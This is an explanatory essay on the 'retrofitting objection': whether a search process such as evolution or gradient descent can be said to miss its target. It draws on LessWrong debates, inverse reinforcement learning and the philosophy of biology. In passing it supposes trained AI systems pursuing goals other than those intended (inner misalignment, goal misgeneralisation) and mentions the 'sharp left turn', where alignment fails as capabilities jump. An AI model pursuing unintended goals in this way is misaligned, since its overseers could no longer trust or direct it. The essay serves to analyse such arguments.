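# The retrofitting objection: can a search process fail to find what it was searching for?

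## What is the retrofitting objection?

The retrofitting objection is a criticism of a common argument about AI misalignment, the problem of AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Writers on misalignment often argue that a process that searched for one thing can produce something else, and their usual example is human evolution. The objection is that anyone can assign a purpose to a search after seeing the result, and can choose one that makes the search count as either a success or a failure. If nothing rules out either choice, then saying that evolution succeeded or failed only reflects which purpose the speaker chose.

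### Search processes and their targets

A search process generates candidates and keeps some of them according to some property, whether or not anyone intends it to. Natural selection is one example, although nobody does the choosing and no stage involves foresight. Organisms differ in their genes, some of these differences affect how many offspring they leave, and the genes of the more prolific organisms become more common in the next generation.

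Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, is another. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers. The training code computes a loss, a single number for how badly the network did on some examples, and then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. The candidates are neighbouring settings of the parameters, and the code uses calculus to find a better one without building and testing the rest.

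A selection criterion is the property that determines whether a candidate survives. Suppose a breeder keeps the calmest dogs of every litter, and the calm dogs tend to be brown. There is selection for calmness, because the breeder keeps dogs for being calm, but only selection of brown fur, because it only accompanies calmness. Now suppose that every calm dog the breeder ever met was brown and every brown dog was calm. Calmness and brownness would then be coextensive criteria, meaning that they pick out the same candidates in every case the search has covered. A list of the surviving dogs would not reveal which one the breeder used.

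The outcome of a search is what it produced, and the target is the standard by which somebody calls that outcome a hit or a miss. The size of a miss is how far the outcome falls short of the best available outcome, as measured by the target. A selection criterion is a fact about causes, so using it as the target, which is a standard of success, needs an argument, even if the step is a natural one. Retrofitting is choosing the target without such an argument, after seeing the outcome, so that the outcome fits it (or fails it).

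Because people design AI systems, a trained system has two further candidates for the target. The intended goal is what the designers wanted the system to do. The written objective is the loss or reward function that the training code computes. If a designer wants a tidy room but rewards a robot for every object it lifts off the floor, the two differ, and the robot may end up pursuing neither.

### The argument from evolution

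The biological example relies on inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how much an organism helps spread copies of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. An aunt who helps raise her niece adds to her inclusive fitness because the niece carries some of the same genes.

Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, gave the argument its best-known recent form in a 2022 post that TekhneMakre and Cannell (2023) quote at the start of *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. Soares argues that apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and could not have reasoned their way to either from a theory of genetic fitness. Humans gained the ability to reason this way, but they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and mate for the sake of their genes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, makes the same point with the example of ice cream, which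 humans came to prefer after "training" on nothing but inclusive genetic fitness, even though it did not exist in the environment that shaped them. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares hopes it is uncontroversial that humans do not maximise their genetic fitness, even though many of them care a great deal about having children.

So the argument runs: evolution selected for genetic fitness; humans pursue other things; therefore a trained AI may pursue something other than what its training selected for. The name for the general pattern is inner misalignment, the case in which a search selects by one standard and its product pursues something else. (Goal misgeneralisation is a close relative: a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, though both fitted its training.)

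Much of the published criticism disputes the inference to the conclusion. One example is Quintin Pope's 2023 post, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a sudden leap in an AI's capabilities that its alignment does not survive. The retrofitting objection instead challenges the justification for the first premise, that evolution searched for genetic fitness.

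Even the name of the supposed target is disputed. In the comments on the TekhneMakre–Cannell dialogue, one reader complained that "inclusive genetic fitness" conflates a property of organisms (inclusive fitness) with a property of genes (how common a variant is in the population). Cannell answered that he had taken the term to mean the first, roughly the fitness of an individual's shared genotype.

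### The exchange of October 2023

The sharpest wording of the objection comes from an argument on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) uses Soares's example to argue for the opposite conclusion. It takes evolution's "utility function", the quantity evolution pushes up, to be something like the number of copies of human genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1 on this scale, humans score more than 10,000. By that measure human intelligence was a great success for evolution, and Cannell concluded that evolution had solved alignment in the only sense that matters.

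Cannell did not think the exact measure mattered much. In one footnote he called arguments over its definition nitpicking, and added that anyone who believes they know evolution's true utility function, and that humans fail by it, is deluded. In another he warned against defining peak fitness as anything other than the currently dominant species.

A commenter who posts as TekhneMakre objected at once that evolution promotes genes that increase their relative frequency in the population, not their total number of copies. In his example, gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but each copy makes every organism in the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B makes its carriers reproduce slightly less than non-carriers, but each copy helps every organism reproduce. Gene A takes over and gene B vanishes, even if the species dies out as a result.

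The arithmetic is short. Take organisms that pass on their genes whole. Let non-carriers of A leave *k* offspring each and carriers (1 + *s*)*k*, where *k* sinks as copies of A pile up. If A's share of the population is *p*, its share in the next generation is

*p′* = *p*(1 + *s*)*k* / [*p*(1 + *s*)*k* + (1 − *p*)*k*] = *p*(1 + *s*) / (1 + *sp*).

The common factor *k* cancels, so A's spread depends only on *s*, however much harm A does to the species. With an advantage of 1 per cent (*s* = 0.01), A goes from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in a little over 900 generations, whether the population is growing or collapsing. TekhneMakre added that the case assumes the environment can hold only a limited number of organisms. He thought selection comes closer to favouring sheer numbers while a species is still expanding into free space.

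Another commenter found this perverse. A gene that cut a population from a million to ten while raising its own share to 100 per cent would score highest on relative frequency, but the commenter thought it was surely an evolutionary failure. TekhneMakre rightly asked by what standard it was a failure, and the same question applies to both camps' claims.

Cannell replied that a gene like A can do badly in the long run, and that selection between larger groups works against such genes. TekhneMakre answered that nearly all the selection that produced humans happened between genes within a gene pool, and very little between species. He then stated the objection as a concession. If you run a big search, pick out some extreme thing it produced, and declare that the search was for that thing all along, "then yeah, there's no such thing as misalignment". But he maintained that a process can be "visibly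 searching for Y" and still produce something extreme that is nothing like Y, and he gave selection for relative frequency as his example.

When Cannell restated his view as a search for designs that replicate well in their environment, TekhneMakre called this a "retcon", a term from serial fiction for rewriting in a later instalment what earlier ones had established. Elsewhere in the thread, TekhneMakre asked whether misalignment was possible at all on Cannell's view. He suspected Cannell of holding that there is one overarching process, that everything that happens is a stage of it, and that "misalignment" only ever describes a relation between two of its parts.

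Cannell had already answered this in his original post. He said failure would look like intelligent species dying out because they had become too clever to reproduce. We might then have found the ruins of elephant cities, or traces of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly vanished, but we have found nothing of the kind. He said misalignment with evolution was possible in theory but did not happen.

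This answers the simplest form of the charge, because outcomes can fail his standard, as an extinct species of clever dinosaurs would. But the missing ruins are weak evidence. One commenter pointed out that we would also see no ruins if intelligence were very rare, or if the first intelligent species usually left biology behind altogether. A standard that outcomes can fail may also still be retrofitted. Cannell knew when he wrote that humans number in the billions, and he gave no reason to think that selection depended on the survival of species while brains were evolving. In the case of gene A, it would not. Selection carries the gene to fixation like any other advantageous gene, and the species dies. His footnote about the top of the heap weakens his case further, since it comes close to a rule for inferring the target from whatever won.

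TekhneMakre's argument also has a gap. The two-gene case shows which of two properties causes the outcome in a simple model. That is better than pointing to the winner, but it only identifies a selection criterion. He then treated that criterion as a target and set a demanding standard for meeting it, writing that humans fail because they do not maximise the frequency of their genes "given the opportunities available to them". Cannell's standard was far lower. He counted anything well clear of extinction as success, and told another commenter that nobody calls a person with $100 billion a failure at being wealthy because $100 trillion was conceivable. The two disagreed about what to measure and how much of it was enough, and they often argued about both at once.

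Within days they moved to the longer dialogue, dated 19 October 2023, where TekhneMakre gave up part of his case. Because evolution does not plan, he no longer thought it has a utility function in the sense that matters for AI, which is a ranking of long-run futures from better to worse. He therefore distinguished two kinds of misalignment. An agent is values-misaligned with its maker if the maker has goals and the agent tramples them. It is selection-misaligned with a process if the process selected strongly for X and the agent, a capable planner, tries to achieve a Y that does not look like X. He held that humans are selection-misaligned with the evolution of their own lineage, but that values-misalignment with evolution makes little sense because evolution is not an agent.

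The change is an improvement because the argument from evolution now needs only a selection criterion and a product that pursues something else. Pointing out that evolution has no purposes does not by itself refute that argument. The retrofitting objection still applies, however, because someone has to say what X was.

### The premises and the two conclusions

Freed from the quarrel, the objection comes to this:

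1. To call the outcome of a search a miss, or a hit, is to compare it with a target.
2. For any outcome, there is some target that the outcome meets and some target that it fails.
3. The outcome alone does not show which of these targets was the search's own.
4. So anyone who may choose the target after seeing the outcome can get whichever verdict they like.

A commenter on Cannell's post illustrated premise 3 with evolution. The history of life so far is what we would expect if evolution favoured genes for their future copies in DNA molecules. It also fits if copies in accurate computer simulations count as well, or copies in any format that works like DNA, and one could add such criteria endlessly. These criteria have matched in every case so far, but they would give opposite results for a future in which people upload their minds and abandon their bodies.

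People draw two conclusions from the four steps, but only the weaker one follows. The stronger conclusion is that no search ever misses its target, so the term "misalignment" means nothing. This requires a further premise, that the right target is always the one the outcome meets. Steps 1 to 4 don't support that premise, and step 3 counts against it. The weaker conclusion is that the claim that a search missed means nothing until something other than the outcome has fixed the target.

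The strong conclusion entered the debate when TekhneMakre ascribed it to Cannell, who rejected it. "Of course there is always misalignment", he wrote, between the competing components of one evolutionary process. He did come near it once, when he defined the utility function of an optimisation process as whatever function *F* has a rate of change that describes the direction in which the process moves. On that definition, a process could at worst move slowly towards its target, never away from it, because the target is defined as wherever the process is heading.

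One unnamed reader, commenting on the dialogue, did defend something like the strong conclusion outright, though only for natural selection. The reader wrote that we will go on evolving whatever we do, and that "We can never be misaligned with it, it's just what's happening." This position is coherent. If "natural selection" means only that things which keep making more of themselves become common, then no outcome could count as a failure or a success for it, including Cannell's 10,000-fold increase.

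The view does not apply to search processes in general, and nobody in either thread claimed that it did. TekhneMakre's example of a program that searches for chip layouts with low latency (short signal delays) shows why. If the program returns a slow chip, nobody concludes that it was searching for slow chips, because the engineers' specification existed before the result.

The weak conclusion is much harder to reject, and it applies to claims of success as much as to claims of failure. A contributor to another LessWrong discussion, *Could evolution produce something truly aligned with its own …*, wondered whether viruses are more aligned with evolution than humans are. Viruses clearly are if the measure is the share of an organism's activity that goes into replication, but humans might come out ahead on total replication over the long run if they settle the galaxy. Neither answer is worth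 much without a reason for choosing the measure that doesn't depend on which organism it favors. Statistics has the same problem. *P values and the search for significance* (2017), a column in the journal *Nature Methods*, warns that picking out results because they look interesting once the data are in can invalidate the usual tests of significance. Even if the data are sound, the test loses its force because the same data were used to suggest the hypothesis and then to confirm it.

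## Can every outcome be described as what the search was for?

Yes, and the proof is short. Suppose a search could have ended in any of several outcomes and in fact ended in *a*. A target *T* gives each available outcome a score. The miss is the best score available minus the score achieved:

miss = max *T*(*o*) − *T*(*a*),

where *o* ranges over the available outcomes. The miss is never negative, and it is zero when nothing available would have scored higher.

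Now choose the target after the search has ended. Let *T* be 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for every other. The best available score is 1, the score achieved is 1, and the miss is zero. This zero-miss construction works for any search, because the calculation uses nothing about the search except where it ended. It also has a mirror image. Let *T* be 0 for the outcome that occurred and 1 for every other, and the same outcome misses by 1. (The mirror image needs at least one alternative. If a search could only have ended in one way, its miss is zero by every target.)

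### Three chip layouts

Suppose TekhneMakre's program, which searches for fast chip layouts, can return one of three layouts, with signal delays of 2, 3 and 7 nanoseconds. The engineers want short delays, so they score each layout at minus its delay. If the program returns the 7-nanosecond layout, it scores −7 when the best available score is −2, so the miss is 5. The table shows the miss for each layout, measured against the engineers' target and against the two targets that somebody could construct afterwards.

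| Layout returned | Engineers' target | Target fitted to the result | Mirror-image target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nanoseconds | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 nanoseconds | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 nanoseconds | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The engineers use one target for all three rows, so their verdict depends on what the program did. The fitted target and its mirror image both change from row to row. Verdicts based on these two targets would have been the same whatever the program did, so they give no information about what it did.

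Every outcome hits some target, but it does not follow that every outcome hits the same target. That happens only if the target scores all outcomes equally, since each would need the top score. No single target can make every outcome a miss either, because the outcome that scores highest is a hit. Anyone who finds that every search misses must be changing the target from case to case.

If the target can be chosen freely, any outcome can be called aligned or misaligned, so either side can be accused of retrofitting. Someone who measures evolution's success by head count because humans number in the billions has chosen a target to match the outcome. Measuring it by conscious devotion to spreading one's genes, because humans lack it, is also retrofitting, since that target was chosen so that the outcome would miss it.

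The definition also means that the size of a miss is measured against the best available outcome. One commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* observed that Cannell stressed how much worse things could have gone for evolution, for example if nobody had cared about their children or kin. The commenter preferred to stress how much better they could have gone, if men paid their life savings to be sperm donors. Both points are true, but only the commenter's bears on the size of the miss, because a species can be far from extinction and still fall well short of the best it could have done.

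It is hard to find a rule that separates real targets from fake ones, even though a target that singles out one outcome and scores everything else at zero seems like a trick that nobody would seriously propose. Researchers who try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour have met the same difficulty.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised it in a 2018 post on coherence arguments. These are arguments that an agent will make self-defeating choices unless it acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function (a numerical score for how much it wants each thing). The standard illustration is a person who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap to a preferred fruit. After three swaps, a trader can return this person to the original fruit, three pennies poorer. Some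 people argue from this that a very intelligent system would not make such self-defeating choices, so we should model it as maximising a utility function, and that systems that do that are dangerous.

Shah answered that every system, intelligent or not, maximises some utility function. Let *h* be the history of the world so far, and let *U*(*h*, *x*) be 1 if *x* is the action the system would take after *h*, and 0 otherwise. The system then scores 1 at every step, and a system that acted differently would score less. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises the utility function built from its twitches. This applies the zero-miss construction to each action in turn.

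The construction needs a small change for systems that can end. Suppose a robot's normal behaviour gets it switched off after three steps, for a total of 3. If it did something else at the third step, survived to the tenth and otherwise behaved normally, it would collect 9, so its normal behaviour would no longer be the best. Setting *U* to zero from the first departure onwards fixes this.

Shah's construction also assumes that a utility function can score entire histories, including the system's own actions. The construction can fail if the function can score only states of the world. For example, an agent that pays to go from state A to state B, from B to C and from C back to A cannot be following a ranking of the three states, because A would have to rank above itself.

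Critics of Shah reply that people train AI systems on results, and that such training would soon weed out a preference for going round in circles. That may well be right, but Shah claimed only that the coherence theorems don't lead to goal-directed behaviour without some further fact, such as this one about training. He thinks that people probably will build goal-directed systems, for other reasons. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against him that coherence still creates a pressure towards such behaviour. She also points out that a twitching creature need not be maximising twitches, since it could equally be indifferent between all outcomes.

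### A reward that every policy maximises

Indifference is a standing problem in inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives a number for each thing the system does, and trains the system to collect as much reward as it can. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) starts instead from an agent's behaviour, assumes that it is optimal, and looks for the reward function that the behaviour optimises. One motive is that rewards are hard to write by hand. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of driving, where the programmer would have to list and weight everything that matters, from red lights to pedestrians.

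Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions usually fits the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. The extreme case is a reward that never varies. Suppose an agent receives *c* at every step, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Its total is

*c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + … = *c* / (1 − γ),

whatever it does. Every policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) is then optimal, and that includes driving on the pavement. A constant reward is the one kind of target that all outcomes hit.

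To get a useful answer, Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This heuristic is sensible, but it is an extra assumption that nothing in the driver's behaviour shows to be true. According to *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), much of the later research has also gone into adding enough structure to make the problem well-posed.

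A cleverer algorithm can't simply exclude the constant reward either. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh explain why in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). An agent with a constant reward is indifferent to what happens, so it may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent that wants something. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise the indifferent agent would therefore be wrong about the agent that wants something.

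More observation can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch generated a random reward, computed the best policy for it, and tried to infer the reward from complete knowledge of that policy and the environment. The reward they inferred led to nearly the same policy, but that does not establish that it was the original reward. They showed that they could recover the true reward, up to an added constant, if they also observed the agent discounting the future at a different rate or acting in a sufficiently different environment.

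That success depends on knowing how the agent turns rewards into actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch assume an agent that randomises its choices in a known way and is otherwise optimal. Real people are not like this. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a general theory of how far behaviour leaves rewards undetermined. It concludes that nobody will realistically eliminate both this ambiguity and the errors in the assumed model of behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

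### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how rational a person is. They describe the person by two unknowns, a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the resulting policy π = *p*(*R*) perfectly, but has to guess which *p* and *R* produced it.

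Any reward function *R* is compatible with the policy π, because a planner *p* could produce π regardless of the reward it receives. For example, a man who loses every game of chess may be a poor player who wants to win or a superb player who wants to lose, and his moves are the same in both cases. Guessing wrong can lead to a large loss. Whatever a would-be helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the greatest loss possible.

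Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three explanations that fit any policy whatever:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π regardless.
- The reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the lowest immediate reward.

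The reward of 1 for whatever the agent does is the zero-miss construction again, and by that standard the agent never loses anything. If the reward is −1 instead, the agent falls short by 1 at every step.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation, does not solve this problem, though it works for many similar problems in machine learning. They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any explanation that fits the policy π, applying the planner to the reward gives π, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of π itself. Each of the three contrived explanations consists of π and a brief instruction, so they are about as short as an explanation can be.

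Worse, for every explanation of a person's behavior, there is another in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want. Both explanations predict the same behavior, and the program for the second is hardly any longer. So we cannot even use simplicity to tell whether a person likes or hates what they choose.

A realistic explanation is probably longer than the contrived ones, because it has to record where people are irrational and by how much. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of those people's preferences would have to say how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the realistic explanation is longer is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. The formal results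 also assume a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could devise one in which the true explanation has the shortest code.

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, which nobody could derive from observed behaviour alone: beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They do not conclude that preferences are unknowable.

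The argument also applies to search processes, with the target in place of the reward and the search's competence in place of the planner. A slow chip could come from a poor search for fast chips or an excellent search for slow ones, and we can't tell which by preferring the simpler description. The same goes for evolution. Armstrong and Mindermann remark in passing that human goals are "certainly" not roughly the same as evolution's. They may be right, but by the logic of their theorem they could not have learned this only from what evolution produced. However, their theorem is about an observer who sees only behaviour. An engineer can also read the chip program's code, and a biologist can study what causes some organisms to leave more offspring than others.

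### The target as the direction of change

Cannell defined the utility function as the *F* whose rate of change gives a process its direction. This definition looks like a way to avoid arbitrary choices. He thought that for evolution in general, *F* could only be "pattern measure", roughly how widely a pattern has copied itself. He compared replicators' tendency to replicate with the tendency of entropy (physical disorder) to increase.

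More than one function fits the definition. Gene A takes over its species while driving down everybody's reproduction. Suppose the population is now shrinking while the gene's share is still rising. That share qualifies as *F*. The number of organisms is falling, so the negative of that number also qualifies, and on that choice evolution is searching for extinction. Cannell's preferred measure, the total number of copies of A, fits worse than either, because it falls along with the population once nearly every organism carries A. His reply about selection between groups does not help, because it predicts later changes, while his definition refers to the current direction of change.

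Some processes have no function *F* that keeps rising as they run. For example, three types of animal might beat one another as in rock, paper, scissors, so that each becomes common in turn and the population eventually returns to its starting mix. No function of the mix can rise throughout that cycle, because it must return to its starting value when the mix does. A cooling cup of coffee does have an *F*, since the total entropy of the coffee and the room keeps rising, but it would be odd to call the cooling a successful search.

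Under the definition at the start of this section, a process can still fail in one way. It can raise *F* for as long as it moves and then stop at a low peak when a higher one is nearby. But if many functions rise along the path, a defender of the process can choose one that peaks exactly where it stopped, and by that function the process did not fail.

A stricter, more useful version would require *F* to give the direction of movement from every state the process could be in, including states it never visited. If the process always moves straight up the slope of *F*, at a speed equal to the steepness, its movements from all these states determine *F* up to an added constant. But we can't get this *F* from the outcome, because the path a process took does not show where it would have gone from other states. To work that out, we need to know how the process operates.

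### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

A similar dispute arises about institutions. The slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" comes from Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who applied cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, to organisations. Beer meant it as advice to start from what an organisation does when trying to understand it, rather than from its mission statement or the good intentions of the people in charge. He saw no point in saying that a system's purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do.

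Taken literally, the slogan states the zero-miss construction. In April 2025, the essayist Scott Alexander attacked this literal reading by listing its absurd consequences. The purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two thirds of its patients, the purpose of the Ukrainian military would be to get stuck in a years-long stalemate with Russia, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. Alexander explained that the hospital tries to cure as many patients as possible, but curing cancer is hard. He also noted that whenever one country wins a war against another, the slogan would imply that the losing army had been set up to lose.

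The slogan also gives no way to tell an aim from a side effect. The buses both carry passengers and emit carbon dioxide, and anyone who uses the slogan but calls only one of these results the purpose has chosen it on some other basis.

Many readers replied that hardly anybody means the slogan literally. Their best argument concerned long-running failures. Alexander had mentioned Iran's intelligence service, which has repeatedly failed to stop Israel from infiltrating Iran's nuclear programme. The readers argued that if a government keeps paying for an agency that fails at its official task, it must be getting something else for its money. They suggested jobs for loyalists, the suppression of dissent at home, or the appearance of doing something useful.

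This is a good argument, and it is close to what Beer had in mind. If people know about a failure, could fix it and leave it alone, that tells us something about what they want. But the outcome is only part of the evidence. Two hospitals might each cure two thirds of their cancer patients, one because its doctors already use the best treatments available, the other because its managers have refused for ten years to buy an equally cheap drug that they know would cure more people. The outcomes are identical, but only the second hospital gives us a reason to suspect another purpose. The inference depends on what else was available, what the managers knew and how they responded.

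A failure can last a long time despite a cheap remedy without being anyone's goal. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, found that deaths in a maternity ward fell sharply when doctors disinfected their hands. Many doctors ignored his finding for decades because they did not believe it, not because they secretly wanted their patients to die.

Alexander proposed prediction as the test. He claimed he would predict the behaviour of Iranian intelligence better than an opponent who was not allowed to assume that it aims to stop Israeli infiltration. One reader doubted this, and thought someone who assumed the agency puts suppressing dissent and employing loyalists ahead of that aim might do better. The test is reasonable, but the agency's past failures cannot settle the dispute, because each side has to predict what the agency will do next.

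Another reader gave a neater example, the alchemists, who looked for the philosopher's stone and discovered chemical reactions instead. By the slogan, their purpose was to discover chemical reactions. But if an alchemist had only wanted new reactions, he would have put the stone aside after making it and gone on mixing chemicals. Nobody expects that he would have. Since no alchemist ever made the stone, we base that expectation on what we know about alchemists.

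Natural selection has no managers who could notice a failure and decide to tolerate it, so the argument from tolerated failure does not apply to it. That leaves less evidence about its target, and all of it has to come from what causes some traits to spread and others to disappear.

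## What could fix a search's target apart from its result?

Three things can exist before a search produces its result: the designer's intention, a criterion written into the procedure, and the property that causes the search to keep some candidates and discard others. Any of them could serve as a target that nobody chose to fit the result. In a well-run search all three coincide, so people have no reason to ask which one they mean by "what the search was looking for".

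### The designer's intention

The engineers who run the chip program want short delays, so a slow chip misses the target they intended. People usually judge artefacts by their makers' intentions too. *Function and Teleology*, a handbook chapter, gives the example of windscreen wipers, which are on a car because the manufacturer put them there to remove water. A wiper that has only ever smeared the glass is still a bad wiper.

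An intention is a good target only if there is evidence of it besides the product. The philosopher Elliott Sober explains why in *Philosophy of Biology* (1993). Someone who believes that God designed each species can explain a badly adapted animal by saying that God did not want it well adapted, and some account of God's wishes will fit any animal. Sober compares this to Sherlock Holmes finding a bullet, large footprints and the ash of a particular cigar. Whether these clues implicate Moriarty or help clear him depends on whether he uses guns, has large feet and smokes that brand. Holmes needs separate evidence of these traits, because he could make any suspect fit by inferring them from the crime scene. The engineers' intention meets this requirement because they wrote down what they wanted before the program ran.

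Natural selection has no designer, so it has no target set by a designer's intention. Even where there is a designer, the intention may have no effect on the search. Suppose engineers want a fast chip but mistakenly run a program that minimises size, and it returns a small, slow one. The engineers did not get what they intended, but the program did find the smallest chip, so the case is not evidence that a search for one thing can produce another.

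### The written criterion

The correct chip program contains a line that scores each layout and keeps the highest-scoring one. By that criterion, the search misses its target when its result's score falls short. A written criterion is usually more precise than an intention, and anyone can check that it has not changed since the search began.

The written score can still disagree with the engineers' intention about the same chip. Suppose the program estimates delays with a simulator, and a bug makes the simulator report 1 nanosecond for a layout that takes 7. It reports the correct delays for the other two layouts, which take 2 and 3 nanoseconds. The program then returns the slowest of the three. It misses by 5 nanoseconds if the target is what the engineers intended, and by nothing if the target is the written score. Both figures are correct, and neither depends on choosing a target after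 the search.

Natural selection has no written criterion either. Genes influence how an organism grows, but no stretch of DNA lists the traits that selection should favor.

A process may also fail to follow its own rules. Suppose a kennel's rulebook tells the staff to keep the calmest dogs of every litter, but the man in charge hates noise, so he keeps the dogs that don't bark, even frightened ones, and rejects calm dogs that greet him loudly. After twenty years the kennel is full of quiet, nervous dogs. The kennel has missed the rulebook's target, but nobody was selecting for calmness. Other rules may be followed but have no effect. If the rulebook bars dogs over a metre tall and no dog ever grows that tall, the rule has never affected which dogs stayed.

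To learn what the kennel has been selecting for, we would have to find out what makes the man keep a dog.

### Sober's sorting toy

Sober made this idea precise in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) and illustrated it with his young son's toy. The toy is a closed cylinder with discs across it at several levels. Each disc has holes, which are large in the top disc and smaller in each disc below. All the balls start at the top. Shaking the cylinder sends the smallest balls to the bottom, while the bigger ones stop higher up. Balls of the same size happen to have the same colour. In Luque's version, in *From Toys to Games* (2016), the smallest balls are green.

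There was selection for smallness but only selection of green, because a ball's size lets it through the holes and its colour makes no difference. The same distinction applies to the breeder's calm brown dogs. The blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) quotes Sober: "'Selection for' focuses on causes; 'selection of' picks out effects."

Sober (2010) repeats the exact definition in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*: there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully in that population. Selection of a trait requires only that organisms with the trait are fitter on average than those without it, as Sober (2008) explains in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*.

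In the original batch, the small balls are exactly the green ones, so no amount of shaking will show which property determines the result. Testing that requires shaking again with a small red ball and a large green one.

| | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Small | reaches the bottom | reaches the bottom |
| Large | stays above | stays above |

When we vary a ball's size and colour separately, only size has an effect. Neither the small red ball nor the large green one was in the original batch, so the evidence about what the toy selects for comes from outside the result we wanted to judge, as the retrofitting objection requires.

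A feeble shake could miss its target. Suppose the holes in the bottom disc admit any ball under 9 millimetres, but after the shake the smallest ball, at 5 millimetres, is still stuck near the top. If the smallest ball to reach the bottom measures 8 millimetres, the shake has missed by 3 millimetres, whatever colour the balls are.

Biologists can do the same with organisms. In nature, hearts that pump blood also make a thumping noise. Sober suggests asking how well animals would do if their hearts thumped without pumping, and how well they would do if someone muffled the noise. Laboratories can run this kind of experiment on two genes that always occur together, by disabling one, then the other, then both, and comparing how the organisms fare. Sober's textbook also describes Bernard Kettlewell's comparison of dark and light peppered moths on trees blackened by pollution and on clean ones.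 The dark moths did better in polluted areas and the light moths did better elsewhere, because birds were less likely to see a moth that matched its tree. So there was selection for darkness only where the trees were dark.

Even the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who attacked the use of "selection for" in evolutionary theory, granted that the toy selects for one property and not the other. Fodor's version has round red marbles, square marbles of another colour, and round holes. He thought that the toy's mechanism settles the matter, because it can't let anything through that isn't round. Sober asked why mechanisms in nature could not settle it in the same way. (Properties that have never come apart, and that nobody can separate by experiment, raise a harder question.)

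Luque makes a different objection, that natural selection often does not work like a filter. Suppose ten healthy birds arrive on an island with plenty of food, and one pair digests food twice as fast as the others, which gives it more time to breed. That pair's genes spread faster than the rest, although no bird dies young and every pair has chicks. Luque made an animation of a similar process, in which each blue ball adds two copies of itself per generation and each red ball adds one. After five generations there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones, and the program has removed none. This is a good reason not to picture every search as a filter. But Sober's definition mentions reproductive success, not survival, so it covers the birds even though the toy does not.

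The causal approach also has limits. It is hard to apply to the distant past, because selection tends to destroy the alternatives that an experiment would need. Sober gives the example of the human brain. There may well have been selection for large brains, but the ancestral variants they competed against are gone. Identifying a cause also doesn't set a standard for success or failure, since nobody would say that a large ball has failed at anything.

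### How a heart can malfunction

Philosophers of biology have worked for half a century on how a thing's causes can set a standard that it may fail to meet, because biologists routinely say both that hearts are for pumping and that some hearts fail to pump. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed an etiological theory of function, which is based on causal origins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), the theory holds that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump, not because they make a sound, so pumping is their function.

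Wright meant his analysis of function to cover artefacts as well as organs, but Christopher Boorse objected that it was too broad. He imagined a scientist who notices chlorine gas leaking from a hose and is knocked out by the gas before he can mend the hose. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there. On Wright's analysis, the function of the leak is to release gas, which is absurd.

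Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander avoided such cases by tying functions to natural selection. On their view, a trait is for whatever its ancestors did that caused selection to keep them. The leak has no ancestors and beat no rivals, so it has no function. González de Prado and Saborido describe this as perhaps the most popular account of purpose in biology. It allows a heart to malfunction as follows:

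1. In past generations, animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring than animals whose hearts pumped badly.
2. Pumping therefore helps explain why animals have hearts today. Thumping doesn't.
3. A newborn's heart belongs to this line of hearts because the newborn inherited the genes for growing one. It belongs whether or not it works.
4. Its function is therefore to pump. If a hole between its chambers stops it from pumping properly, it has a function that it does not perform.

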